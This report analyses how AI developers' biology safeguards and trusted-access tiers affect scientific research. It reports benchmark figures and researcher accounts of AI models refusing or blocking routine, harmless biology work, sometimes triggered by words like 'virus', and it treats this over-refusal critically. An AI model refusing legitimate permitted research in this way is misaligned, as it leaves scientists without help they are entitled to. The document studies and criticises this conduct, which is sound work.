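On *RefusalBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the human-protein requests and its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 76.6%. Both refused every request in the riskiest group, so on this test the stricter model blocked far more harmless work but no more dangerous work. The benchmark can't rule out other benefits, such as better resistance to people who disguise their requests. Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* leaderboard later added Opus 4.8, at 57%, though partly different AI judges scored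 its answers. As of late November, the leaderboard listed no Fable, GPT-6 or Gemini 4 model.

Wintermute and colleagues found that most of the agents they tested refused more of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones. The wording of the tasks helps explain this, because the team kept obvious warning words out of the hazardous tasks, while the routine ones were full of terms such as "pathogen". The result does show that the safeguards responded heavily to vocabulary. Most refusals came from the companies' filters before the model had examined any data. Filtering by vocabulary is a poor way to distinguish a scientist developing an antivenom from someone making a toxin.

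Other results suggest that developers can do better at separating risky questions from legitimate ones. Marshall and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro twice, and its refusals of risky questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5% with almost no change in its answers to benign ones. xAI reports that its Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, making it the only model tested to exceed 50% on both. On its other biology benchmarks, LatchBio found no mistaken refusals by Grok 4.6. If a developer's classifier blocks much more harmless work than a competitor's for the same protection, the developer can't justify the difference by pointing to its trusted-access tier, because it could improve the classifier instead.

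### Research lost, delayed or never attempted

None of these tests measures the effect on scientific research. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives BioTIER results for 13 models and cautions against using a high refusal rate to infer how much legitimate users lose. A low refusal rate doesn't show this either.

A benchmark gives every question equal weight. Suppose a classifier blocks 1,000 requests in a week. Students sent 990 of them and got a good answer from a weaker model within a minute. The other ten came from a group working on a vaccine, whose project stalled for a month. If the classifier stopped blocking the students, blocks would fall by 99%, but nearly all of the loss would remain.

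Counts of real users' blocked requests can also fall because refusals discourage people from asking. After several refusals, a virologist may stop submitting questions, or may never design the analysis that needed the model. The developer then records fewer blocks, even though her research has suffered more. Benchmarks avoid this problem because the testers keep asking, but they don't measure how many scientists have given up.

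To estimate *V*, someone would have to follow projects instead of individual questions. Anthropic and OpenAI could do this as they admit laboratories to their tiers. If they had more qualified applicants than places, they could admit laboratories by lottery and compare how quickly the admitted and waiting laboratories finished similar work. The waiting laboratories would show how much the public default slows research, and the admitted ones would show how much of that delay the tier removes.

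## What Anthropic and OpenAI did with their defaults and tiers, 2025 to 2026

Without a lottery of that kind, the best evidence on how tiers affect science is what Anthropic and OpenAI have done since 2025. Supporters predict that a strict default paired with a tier will do science little harm. This requires the tier to open soon after the restriction begins and to admit the scientists the restriction affects. Critics predict that the tier will entrench the default, with developers no longer improving the public model for biologists once their most important customers can use the tier instead. Both could be right, since a tier might serve vetted scientists well while everyone else stays blocked.

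| Date | Developer | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Activated stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4, aimed at a narrow set of questions about biological weapons |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Set up a special access programme for selected institutions |
| 16 April 2026 | OpenAI | Launched GPT-Rosalind for approved enterprise customers in the United States |
| 29 May 2026 | OpenAI | Offered GPT-Rosalind to selected biodefence developers and government partners |
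| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Launched Fable 5, which passed most biology requests to a weaker model |
| 7 August 2026 | Anthropic | Unblocked many health and classroom questions |
| 27 August 2026 | Anthropic | Offered scientists cheap subscriptions, with biologists limited to Opus models |
| 11 September 2026 | OpenAI | Opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide |
| 17 September 2026 | Anthropic | Opened the Life Sciences Verification Program publicly |
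| November 2026 | Anthropic | Released Fable 5.2, which still passes flagged biology requests to Opus 5 |

### One hundred days without an open tier

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). The safeguards were narrow, and Anthropic exempted some users by hand. Most biologists had little need for a formal tier because the public models still helped with much ordinary research.

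That changed with Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In Anthropic's tests, the underlying model had outperformed models built for work on proteins at predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapies use the tested virus as a carrier, but similar skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 and said some biomedical researchers and companies would be able to join a biology tier "in the coming weeks".

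On 12 June Anthropic suspended Fable for all customers to comply with a US export-control directive, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. HLTH's *Anthropic Launches Claude Science* (2026) reports that access was back by 3 July, so customers were without Fable for up to three weeks.

The August update helped patients, students and clinicians but left virology, toxicology and molecular design blocked. On 27 August Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for a year. Biologists and chemists could take up the offer, but only to use Opus models. This was odd because Anthropic's existing grants for scientists had mostly gone to the biological sciences. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that the first participants had joined the biology tier.

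IntuitionLabs still described the tier as invite-only on 5 September. Anthropic opened it publicly on 17 September, 100 days after Fable 5's launch. Some organisations had access by day 79. There were probably not many, since Anthropic said at the start of September that Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of US organizations".

A hundred days is a short wait for a research project, but it was longer than Fable 5 spent as Anthropic's best public model. Fable 5.1 replaced it after 84 days, before an ordinary biologist could apply for fuller access. If each new model started with a wait this long, biologists outside the first group would always be about one model behind. That has not happened since, because the programme was already open when Mythos 5.2 came out in November.

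Anthropic developed the programme with the US government, which may account for some of the delay. In June, Anthropic planned to give a small number of researchers Fable 5 with its biology and chemistry safeguards removed. The programme that opened to vetted scientists in September keeps some of those safeguards, but it covers Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos.

### What biologists lost in the meantime

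Anthropic says its protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of the drug design process by about ten times, and that nine of the 14 proteins they targeted yielded strong candidates for drug design. This is a company's account of its own product, and it covers only some steps in a process that takes years. But if an outside laboratory could have gained even a fraction of that speed, a 100-day wait significantly delayed its work.

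Biologists could still use the Opus models in the meantime, and those models improved over the summer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 on all of the company's life-science tests, with a lead of 7.7 percentage points on predicting how changes to a protein's sequence affect its function. By August, Fable was passing its blocked biology requests to Opus 5. Researchers could also use Claude Science, a set of tools for analysing data and preparing manuscripts, without special access. So biologists probably had better AI help in August than in May, although they were falling behind physicists in the help they could get.

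The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of the coverage the tier needed to make up for the delay. Suppose again that *V* is 100 units a year, *M* is 50, friction is 0.1 and no misuse goes elsewhere. In the first 100 days, with no tier, the default loses about 27 units. To keep the first year's loss below the 50 units of harm prevented, the tier would need about 77% coverage from the day it opened, which is very unlikely for a programme that had just started with some US organisations.

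Falling back to Opus makes the requirement much easier to meet. If Opus preserves 40% of the value, *V* is 60 and about 26% coverage is enough. If Opus also gives malicious users a fifth of the help they wanted, the required coverage rises to about 51%. These inputs are invented, but they show that the weaker model's quality can matter as much as the tier's opening date.

Opus 5 has not kept up with Fable. The table uses scores that Anthropic published on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test in which AI agents do scientific research.

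| Period | Best public model | Its score | Model for flagged biology requests | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Fable 5 | 24.7% | Opus 5 | 29.0% |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 52.6% | Opus 5 | 29.0% |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 74.6% | Opus 5 | 29.0% |

In August, a scientist whose request went to Opus 5 lost nothing by this measure, because the difference between the two models was within the margin of error. By November she lost about 46 points, even though Anthropic had not tightened its rule on research.

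This probably overstates the loss, because the test covers science in general and some biology tasks may need less skill than others. A biologist can also choose Opus 5.5 directly instead of sending Fable a request that will be passed to a less capable model. Opus 5.5 scored 58.7%, which cuts the gap to about 16 points, although its stronger biology safeguards may block her request. The danger of open access may also have grown as Fable improved, so a larger loss does not by itself make the default wrong. But a developer can't assume that a restriction causes the same loss in the third release as in the first.

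### OpenAI's earlier start

In June 2025, OpenAI announced both a cautious public default and more helpful models for vetted institutions. The following month it classified ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer, as highly capable in biology and released it with extra safeguards, according to *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026). OpenAI's special access programme also began in 2025, so selected institutions could get fuller help well before Anthropic had a formal biology tier.

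OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026. To use it, an organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and restrict the model to approved users. Yunyun Wang, OpenAI's life-sciences product lead, said the limits were meant to maximise use while reducing the potential for misuse (Axios, *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*).

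On the same day, OpenAI released a free plugin that connects its models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. Anyone can use it with the company's ordinary models. The launch only partly fits the critics' prediction that vetted users get the improvements first, because the public got something useful at the same time as vetted organisations got the better model. However, the plugin makes a model better at looking things up, which doesn't help a scientist whose question the safeguards block.

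The May expansion is the strongest evidence for the supporters' prediction. The World Health Organization had just declared an Ebola outbreak in central Africa a public health emergency, and the strain had no licensed vaccine. Buntz reports that the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, was using GPT-Rosalind in its work to develop vaccines faster, including for this outbreak. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was using the model to help design and evaluate medical countermeasures. A tier that reaches groups like these can recover a lot of value even with few members. Nobody has yet reported how much the model sped up their work.

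OpenAI limited the April launch of GPT-Rosalind to the United States and did not open it to eligible organisations worldwide until 11 September, 148 days later. That delay was longer than Anthropic's 100 days, but it harmed science differently. Anthropic had released a powerful model that the public could use for almost everything except biology, whereas OpenAI had released a specialised model, and a laboratory in Germany could still do as much with OpenAI's public models as before. Its scientists may still have lost ground to American competitors.

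GPT-Rosalind is a separate model, so access to it also doesn't loosen the limits on OpenAI's ordinary models. GPT-5.5 refused nearly half of the routine research tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal. A scientist who hits those limits needs either GPT-Rosalind or the separate tier for OpenAI's mainline models, and OpenAI asks for an organisational affiliation for both. Whether the tiers make the public limits nearly harmless therefore depends on how many qualified scientists can't get into either. A list of famous customers doesn't show how many there are, because it leaves out the scientists who were excluded.

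### Comparing the developers

Having a tier does not seem to be enough to make a developer strict. By early 2026, OpenAI had a programme for institutions while Anthropic had only individual exemptions, yet benchmarks don't show that OpenAI's public models were stricter. GPT-5.5 refused far fewer of BioTIER's general biology questions than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 did, and its refusal rate on RefusalBench's human-protein requests was between those of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

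Anthropic launched Fable 5 with the strictest default of all when it had no biology tier open. So a company can set a strict default without a tier, and OpenAI's results suggest that a tier doesn't always lead to a strict default. Two companies are too few to support a firmer conclusion, particularly as they differ in their customers, models and views of the danger.

A developer that has never offered biologists a tier would make a better comparison. If its blocks on harmless questions fell as quickly as Anthropic's before September 2026 and kept falling afterwards while Anthropic's stalled, the tier would be a plausible cause of the stall. Google, Meta or xAI could be that developer, provided it gives vetted biologists no more access than the public. The earlier results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.6 show that Google and xAI can stop risky requests without blocking most legitimate ones.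 But each result is a single measurement of a default and would have to be matched to the dates of any special access.

### Whether the biology default has become entrenched

Since June Anthropic has kept professional biology restricted through three releases of Fable. Its advice to the people affected has changed more than the restriction has, which is roughly what critics would expect. In August it told them it was committed to closing the gap through trusted access. In November its *Claude Fable 5.2* told teams whose legitimate work is affected that they could apply to the verification programme, and gave no new figure for reducing biology blocks.

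A supporter would also expect this, because Anthropic never promised to open research to anonymous users and still considers that research dangerous. Harmless questions are a better test of the critics' prediction, but the published measurements were taken before the programme opened. LatchBio tested Fable 5.1 on the day of its release, 16 days earlier, and the test of exam questions is older still.

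Opus 5.5 fits the critics' prediction better. It refused Joshua Quick's saponin question in the month the programme opened, while Opus 5 still answered it. Vetted users can get more permissive safeguards on Opus models.

Greater danger could also explain that change. In Anthropic's test of designing binding proteins, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1, which the company had reserved for vetted users in September. If Anthropic was right to restrict Mythos 5.1 in protein design, it had the same reason to restrict Opus 5.5, whether or not it offered a trusted-access tier.

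This reasoning can entrench strict public limits even without a bad motive. Opus was the fallback for biologists who couldn't use Fable. Once a new Opus model is as capable as the models behind the tier, the same argument applies to it, and its public version gets stricter safeguards too. Fable 5.2 still passes flagged biology requests to Opus 5, although Opus 5.5 is newer and better. If Anthropic goes on like this, the help that an unvetted biologist can count on will stay at about its summer 2026 level, while every other user's improves. The tier makes that easier to accept, because the company can always point to it as a way around the limits.

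Cybersecurity is a useful check because Anthropic restricts it in much the same way and opened a trusted-access tier for it first. In April 2026, Anthropic began giving selected defenders access to a Mythos model through Project Glasswing, which it later extended to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. On 1 September, with the tier well established, it loosened the public default to allow searches for software vulnerabilities, and users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session.

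So a tier does not always stop a default from being loosened. But the critics' argument is about commercial pressure, and cybersecurity is an unusual case. Programmers are among Anthropic's most important customers, most of them are outside the cybersecurity tier, and safeguards that interrupt their work are bad for business. In biology, the best-paying customers are also the most likely to be vetted. The loosening in cybersecurity is good evidence against the claim that every tier will stop a default from being loosened, but weaker evidence against the claim that a tier will do so once it has admitted the most important customers.

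Anthropic does not seem to be keeping people out of the public model to earn more, since it charges the same per token for Mythos 5.2 as for Fable 5.2. The privacy terms are less equal. Some Fable customers can arrange for Anthropic not to retain their data, and some vetted cybersecurity customers can keep such an arrangement for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic mentions no such exception for life scientists, whose data it keeps for 30 days by default until a new system lets them store it themselves. A drug company with an unpublished molecule might consider that a serious drawback of joining.

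### Why Anthropic loosened the default in August

Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier 41 days before its tier opened publicly, possibly because of pressure from excluded users. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers once it emerged that Fable would reroute questions on biology and other subjects. Similar pressure over Anthropic's secret limits on AI development led it to drop the secrecy within weeks, the Center for AI Safety reports. If complaints also changed the biology default, that pressure may fade now that the largest customers can apply to the tier.

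The other explanation is that Anthropic was refining its safeguards as a matter of course. On the day it launched Fable 5, before any complaints, it said it hoped to narrow them as soon as possible. It also began keeping users' data for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false positives, which gave it more examples of harmless questions to learn from each week. By September it had made its cybersecurity safeguards more precise as well. If this explanation is right, the safeguards should keep improving whether or not a trusted-access tier exists.

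The content of the August update fits both explanations, pressure and refinement. Questions about symptoms and schoolwork are the easiest to tell apart from weapons research, so an engineer would start with them. They also come from a large group of annoyed customers, so a manager worried about bad publicity would start there too. The 59-day wait between launch and update doesn't rule out pressure, because a more precise classifier took time to build, whereas Anthropic could drop the secrecy of its limits on AI development almost at once. Pressure and refinement may well have worked together, with complaints adding urgency to a change that the engineering made possible.

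Anthropic has not published false-negative figures, which would help show whether it refined the classifier or moved the boundary. If the new classifier misses many more restricted requests than the old one, Anthropic mostly moved the boundary. It could have done that in June, so something other than engineering must have changed its mind. A dated plan from before the launch that already included an August update would be strong evidence of refinement.

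Outsiders could test the prediction about entrenchment by asking Fable the same few hundred harmless questions every month. A slowdown in progress after September would not be enough to prove the critics right, because progress would probably slow anyway once the easiest mistakes were fixed. The testers would also need to compare Fable's biology safeguards with its cybersecurity safeguards over the same months, or with those of a developer that has no biology tier.

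They should also ask a few members of the verification programme to submit the same questions. If a vetted account and a public one both get an answer about a blood test, the tier has not drawn Anthropic's attention away from ordinary users. If the vetted account gets answers for months while the public one is still blocked, Anthropic has fixed the problem only for the people it listens to.

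## Who qualifies for vetted access, and accounts from researchers who do not

Both companies mainly vet organisations, so a scientist's chances of getting a vetted account depend at least as much on where she works and what kind of account she already has as on her training.

### The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

The table compares the two programmes that loosen the safeguards on general-purpose models.

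| | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | An organisation, through someone with authority to sign for it | Teams and organisations, with individual plans excluded at launch |
| Where | No list of countries in the terms | US organisations at first, and only regions that Anthropic serves |
| How long access lasts | No fixed period in the terms | A year for a team, or six months for a high-risk project |
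| Monitoring | OpenAI monitors use, and the organisation must report incidents within 24 hours | Anthropic keeps data for 30 days by default |
| Losing access | At OpenAI's sole discretion, with no appeal in the terms | Anthropic may suspend users it suspects of breaking its policy |

Whoever fills in OpenAI's form must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on the organisation's behalf. The research must also fit the institution's mission. OpenAI accepts a wide range of work, including vaccine development, genomics, public health and supervised teaching.

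The organisation then has to vouch for its own controls. It needs a policy on misconduct and a way for staff to report it, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person who watches for insider threats. If it suspects that someone has misused or stolen an account, it must tell OpenAI within a day. Most of these requirements address risks after approval, which checking an applicant's degree can't cover.

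The terms mostly favour OpenAI, which can end an organisation's access without a refund or add new conditions for keeping it. If someone uses the organisation's credentials in breach of the terms and a third party sues, the organisation usually has to cover OpenAI's costs. This gives the organisation a strong reason to monitor its users, but it could also lead a cautious university lawyer to advise against signing.

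OpenAI's older programme for selected institutions is harder to enter because applicants have to ask their account representative for the application, and laboratories without a contract have no representative.

Anthropic offers two kinds of grant. A *Standard Use* grant covers a team and comes up for renewal every year. A *High-risk Use* grant covers one project and lasts six months. Carter and Butchello's framework makes a similar distinction and requires a specific project only for the most dangerous tools. The shorter grant lets Anthropic review risky work again before it has gone very far.

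Short grants make researchers spend more of their time waiting for approval, though. Suppose a virologist can't start her project until Anthropic approves it, which takes four weeks. With a six-month grant, she waits for four of every 30 weeks, or 13% of the time, compared with 7% for a yearly grant. Anthropic could avoid most later waits by letting her renew before the old grant runs out, but a three-year vaccine project would still need six high-risk grants, each with its own paperwork.

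A virologist may have a long record of blocked questions by the time she applies for vetted access. Those blocks need not count against her, since Anthropic tells users that being blocked does not by itself mean they have broken its rules.

Anthropic has been less clear about whether individuals qualify. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, from 1 September, offered Mythos to "vetted individuals and organizations", but when the life-sciences programme opened publicly later that month, Anthropic excluded people on individual plans. The two positions are compatible if "individuals" meant members of a team, though a scientist who read the first announcement could reasonably have expected to apply alone.

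There is no sign that Anthropic has since changed this rule. Its usage policy in late November said only that each programme has its own eligibility criteria. That month TrustList, a software directory, still described Mythos 5.2 as a model that organisations have to apply for. A directory is weak evidence of a company's rules, but Anthropic would probably have announced such a welcome change.

### Four applicants

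A drug company should have little trouble with either programme, because it has lawyers who can sign the terms and probably already has someone in charge of insider threats. It can also apply for GPT-Rosalind. Its main worry may be confidentiality. Anthropic is introducing a system that would remove much of that worry by letting customers store their own data and, by default, carry out any human review themselves.

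A university laboratory without an enterprise contract has a harder time getting access, but OpenAI's rules don't require the university to be an existing customer. Applicants without an OpenAI organisation number can enter "N/A" on the form, and OpenAI's standard services agreement applies to those without a signed agreement.

The main obstacle is that a professor with a laboratory of five usually lacks the authority to sign a contract for a university, promise that it reviews staff access or accept liability on its behalf. She would have to persuade the research office and the lawyers, who may never have heard of the programme. The same rules can create much more work per person for a small group than for a large one. If the process takes 60 hours of staff time, that is 12 hours for each member of the professor's laboratory, but only 18 minutes for each scientist at a drug company that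 does the same work for 200 of them.

To qualify for Anthropic's programme, the laboratory can't be on an individual plan. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* might meet this requirement, since it is open to academic and non-profit institutions worldwide and starts at a single seat. Standard seats are free, and seats with five times the usage cost $15 a month. But it is unclear from the plan's description whether it makes a laboratory eligible for verification. If it does, the ban on individual plans is only a minor inconvenience for a professor. Otherwise, a laboratory could have a free team account and still not get its virology questions answered.

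A doctoral student on a personal account needs someone more senior to get her access by either route. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* describes a team plan for which the head of a laboratory, or someone of equivalent rank, has to register and then add the lab's members. At OpenAI, the student could be one of the users on her university's application, since the approved uses include "institutionally supervised scientific education". A supervisor who doesn't use AI may see little reason to spend a week on the forms.

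The community-laboratory biologist works in a shared space where amateurs and independent scientists do experiments. Some of these laboratories are registered non-profits, so they could at least apply as organisations. The director could sign OpenAI's form, but would also have to confirm controls such as separation of duties, which means that nobody both has special access and checks how it is used. A laboratory run by three volunteers would struggle to do that. For Anthropic's free plan, the director would have to count as the equivalent of a professor at a non-profit research institution. A biologist who works at home has no organisation, so cannot qualify for either programme.

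The biologist's chance of getting vetted access therefore depends mostly on the laboratory. Two equally skilled people could do the same harmless work, but only the one whose laboratory has a legal identity and a patient director would have a chance of approval.

### What excluded researchers report

Some researchers say online that the gaps in the rules have affected them. Nobody has verified their accounts, and scientists who got access easily had little reason to post, so we can't use the posts to estimate how common the problems are.

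The researcher who started *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'* left Codex working overnight to meet a deadline in August. It stopped and displayed a notice about trusted access. The researcher asked for whatever part of the answer was allowed and got the same notice. The researcher had subscribed for about three years and used OpenAI's tools for genomics, teaching, writing and planning laboratory work.

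Part of this complaint is about unpredictability, because a tool that might stop in the middle of the night is hard to rely on even if it rarely does. The researcher also fears that scientists at selected institutions will get the useful capabilities while ordinary academics in countries such as Brazil get blanket refusals. The post doesn't mention applying for vetted access, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI would have turned this researcher down.

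The virologist in Taiwan, whose university has no institutional account, tried to get access. They said a help-centre bot kept telling them to set up a workspace and apply for trusted access, and there was no human to ask. Yet OpenAI's form does not seem to require an existing account, so the virologist might have been eligible without knowing it, if someone at the university had been willing to sign. OpenAI could fix this without lowering its standards by writing clearer instructions and having a person answer questions.

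The virologist suggested that OpenAI accept a university web page, an institutional identity card or an institutional email address. Carter and Butchello also propose accepting institutional email addresses. All three are easy to provide, but they show only that the university employs the person.

Another post in the thread was about a question on whether cells become more acidic while a virus multiplies inside them. The poster suspected that the safeguards had reacted to the words "virus" and "replication". Vetting could help with a question like that, which is plainly virology, but it is the wrong remedy for a diabetes researcher who reported occasional blocks on completely benign requests and a pause for extra checking at every turn of the conversation. OpenAI should fix those problems for everyone, whether or not they could pass vetting.

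The doctoral student in the United States has worked in immunology for five years and says the limits affect half of their work. The student's department pays for the account, but it is a personal one. Colleagues in the laboratory use a mix of team and individual subscriptions because most of them prefer different AI tools for different tasks. The student had already given OpenAI an identity document and did not understand why that made no difference.

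Another commenter in the thread claimed, without giving figures, that paying for a personal account is the most common arrangement in the life sciences. If that is even roughly right, rules that depend on account type exclude many scientists at legitimate institutions.

After Nigeria's federal government called for work on a Lassa fever vaccine, a vaccine researcher there asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek how the genetic diversity of local strains could guide the design. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and limited their answers. DeepSeek gave much more help, and the researcher now has designs ready for laboratory evaluation.

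Nobody yet knows whether those designs are any good, so this is evidence only of which models answered, not of how good their advice was. The researcher supports biological safeguards in general and does not describe applying to either company's programme. Still, a trusted-access tier ought to reach this kind of work, and OpenAI lists vaccine development among its approved uses. During the Ebola outbreak in May, a large international vaccine funder already had access to GPT-Rosalind. But while a disease is spreading locally, a small laboratory responding to it has to find out that the tier exists, get its institution to sign and wait for a decision.

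### Why developers prefer organisations

Developers can reply that organisations provide oversight individuals lack. Many universities and companies have biosafety committees that review risky experiments and safety officers who inspect laboratories. Colleagues may notice if someone orders strange materials or works odd hours. An organisation can also discipline its staff and has a reputation to lose.

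Unsupervised biology is risky even when the person means well. A model could help someone attempt experiments beyond their training, and if they work alone, nobody may notice a mistake until it has harmed somebody. Community laboratories generally reduce this risk by keeping to low-risk organisms and setting rules for their members, while a person working in a garage may have no such rules.

This reply is a strong argument against admitting people who really do work alone. It is a much weaker argument against admitting the doctoral student, who has an individual subscription but also has a supervisor, a department and presumably the same safety rules as everyone else in the building. The virologist in Taiwan is in the same position. Anthropic can see from the type of account who pays for the model, but that is a poor guide to who supervises the work.

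Institutions can also contribute to the risk, as Anthropic's misuse report showed. Their oversight doesn't protect anyone if they want the dangerous research done. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* notes that the virologists on the shared platform had institutional ties and still tried to obscure the purpose of their work.

### Ways to vet individuals

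The doctoral student proposes yearly checks but would not insist on every check. Transcripts or grant application numbers could serve as evidence of work in the field.

These checks would keep out most novices and impostors. They would be less effective against a trained biologist with bad intentions, who could have a clean record and a long list of publications. A tier for individuals would therefore weaken the strict default against malicious experts who work alone, which is where the default does the most good.

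Whether that is a reason to exclude everyone depends on how many malicious applicants the checks would stop. Suppose, with invented figures, that admitting an honest scientist brings 1 unit of benefit and admitting a malicious one causes 2,000 units of expected harm. Opening the tier to individuals is worthwhile if fewer than about one in 2,000 people admitted are malicious. Suppose also that one in 500 applicants is malicious and the checks admit 80% of the honest ones.

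| Share of malicious applicants admitted | Malicious people among those admitted | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 1 in 8,000 | Yes |
| 25% | About 1 in 1,600 | No |

Nobody knows which row is closer to the truth, but the developer can reduce the risk by limiting what people can do once they have access. It could restrict an individual's account to one described project, as Anthropic does with its high-risk grants, and watch for requests outside that project. This monitoring would cover only what the person types, so it would miss things that a colleague in the next room might notice. But it would reduce the harm a malicious member could do before losing access.

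A developer could also offer individuals limited access with fewer requirements. An unaffiliated biologist who passed an identity check and provided some proof of scientific work might get help with moderately sensitive tasks, such as interpreting how human gene variants affect the response to a medicine. Help with dangerous pathogens would still require an institutional affiliation. This would do little for an independent virologist, but it would help the community-laboratory biologist and many of the students whose projects never involve a pathogen.

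Developers could also separate payment from oversight. A university could confirm that a student works in a particular laboratory and name a supervisor who will take responsibility for her, while she keeps paying for her own subscription. This would suit both the doctoral student and the virologist in Taiwan, provided that the developer required less of the university than OpenAI's current terms do, because a research office is more likely to confirm someone's job than to accept liability for everything they type.

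Any scheme that relies on background checks would also work better in some countries than in others. The doctoral student acknowledged this, calling the checks easy for US citizens and apologising to colleagues abroad. A developer that started with American records would help American students first, and the virologist in Taiwan would be no better off. Confirmation from a university would work in more countries, because universities everywhere keep lists of their staff.

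Trusted-access programmes for cybersecurity may be a partial precedent for biology. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes enrolling in OpenAI's programme and going through the steps of applying to Anthropic's, but one blogger's experience can't establish how either company treats people with no organisation behind them. Mistakes in cybersecurity are also usually easier to repair than mistakes in biology, because defenders can patch a program but can't recall a biological virus that is already spreading. Still, the companies could use their records from these programmes to estimate how often vetted people misuse their access, which would help in deciding whether to vet individual biologists.

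### Missing figures on coverage and friction

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many people have applied to its biology programmes, how many it has approved or how long applicants waited. Outsiders therefore can't estimate with any confidence what share of researchers the programmes reach or how hard it is to get access.

Anthropic also publishes figures on its support for science, but they don't show how many researchers have vetted access. *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) highlights 20 partner organisations and research groups, and says the company has supported hundreds of projects in biology, medicine, physics and other fields. That support consists of free credits and discounted subscriptions. According to Anthropic, any researcher can apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project, so eligibility is broader than for vetting.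 A virologist who receives the full $50,000 could still find that Fable passes her questions to a weaker model.

If the companies publish figures, an approval rate alone could mislead, because it leaves out everyone who never applied. Suppose that 60% of restricted research, by value, takes place at eligible organisations, that half of that research belongs to groups that apply, and that the developer approves 90% of what they apply for. Vetted access would then cover only 27% of restricted research by value (0.60 × 0.50 × 0.90). In the earlier example with no diversion, the strict default needed about 56% coverage to break even.

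On the same figures, a developer would raise coverage most by getting more eligible groups to apply. If they all did, coverage would rise from 27% to 54%. Making every organisation eligible would raise it to 45%, if newly eligible groups applied and won approval at the same rates. Approving every applicant would raise it only to 30%. Shorter forms and better publicity would therefore help more researchers than more lenient reviewers would. The real figures could be different enough to change this conclusion, so they are worth collecting.

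The companies could publish the number of applications and approvals by country and type of institution, along with typical waiting times and common reasons for rejection. This information wouldn't help an attacker much if it were published in broad categories. The companies would also need to survey scientists who never applied, because rejection figures leave out anyone who gave up after talking to a help-centre bot.

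Waiting times also need to be measured carefully. If a developer counted from the day it received a completed form, it would miss any delay inside the applicant's university, like the one Lavinda recorded, when the researchers would also have been without the tool.

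## Evidence from earlier access controls in science

Other parts of science have had access controls for decades, and we can use their records in place of some of the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have not published. None of these controls closely matches a trusted-access tier, so the figures from each need adjusting before we apply them to AI.

### US rules on dangerous pathogens

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a culture collection. No law barred the purchase, but the supplier said he needed an established laboratory. He faxed false details on fake letterhead, giving his home address, and the vials arrived. He attracted suspicion only because he had called to complain about the delay and described his planned experiments.

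The case led to US controls on *select agents*, pathogens and toxins that the government lists because they could do severe harm (Morse, *Pathogen Security*, 2015). From 1997, laboratories had to register before sending or receiving a select agent. After anthrax letters killed five people in 2001, Congress extended the rules to anyone who possessed one. Laboratories had to tighten security and submit the names and fingerprints of staff who needed access. The law barred some people outright, including anyone convicted of a serious crime and most citizens of countries that the United States regarded as sponsors of terrorism.

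In a 2010 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Beatrice Dias and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared research on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus before and after the new laws. They looked at the number of papers, who wrote them and how much US funding each field received. As a control, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium not on the list. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) gives the number of papers per million dollars, which we can use to calculate the change in cost per paper.

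| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacteria | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on *Klebsiella*, the control, also became more expensive, so the rules can't explain the whole rise. Relative to *Klebsiella*, the cost of research rose by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

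Even those figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. Morse points out that the study did not consider what kind of research people were doing, or the cost of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. Biodefence funding also surged after the attacks. New money pays for buildings, equipment and training before it produces papers, so a surge can raise the cost per paper even if the rules stay the same. Dias and colleagues could not match individual grants to papers, which would have helped separate the effect of the rules from that of the funding. Morse helped design the original 1997 rules and may be inclined to defend them, but these criticisms are fair.

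The surge in funding also makes it hard to tell how the rules affected total output. The number of papers on both pathogens rose after 2002. But if funding had grown tenfold while each paper became 3.7 times as expensive, the field would still have published 2.7 times as many papers, and the rules would have seemed harmless judging by the total alone.

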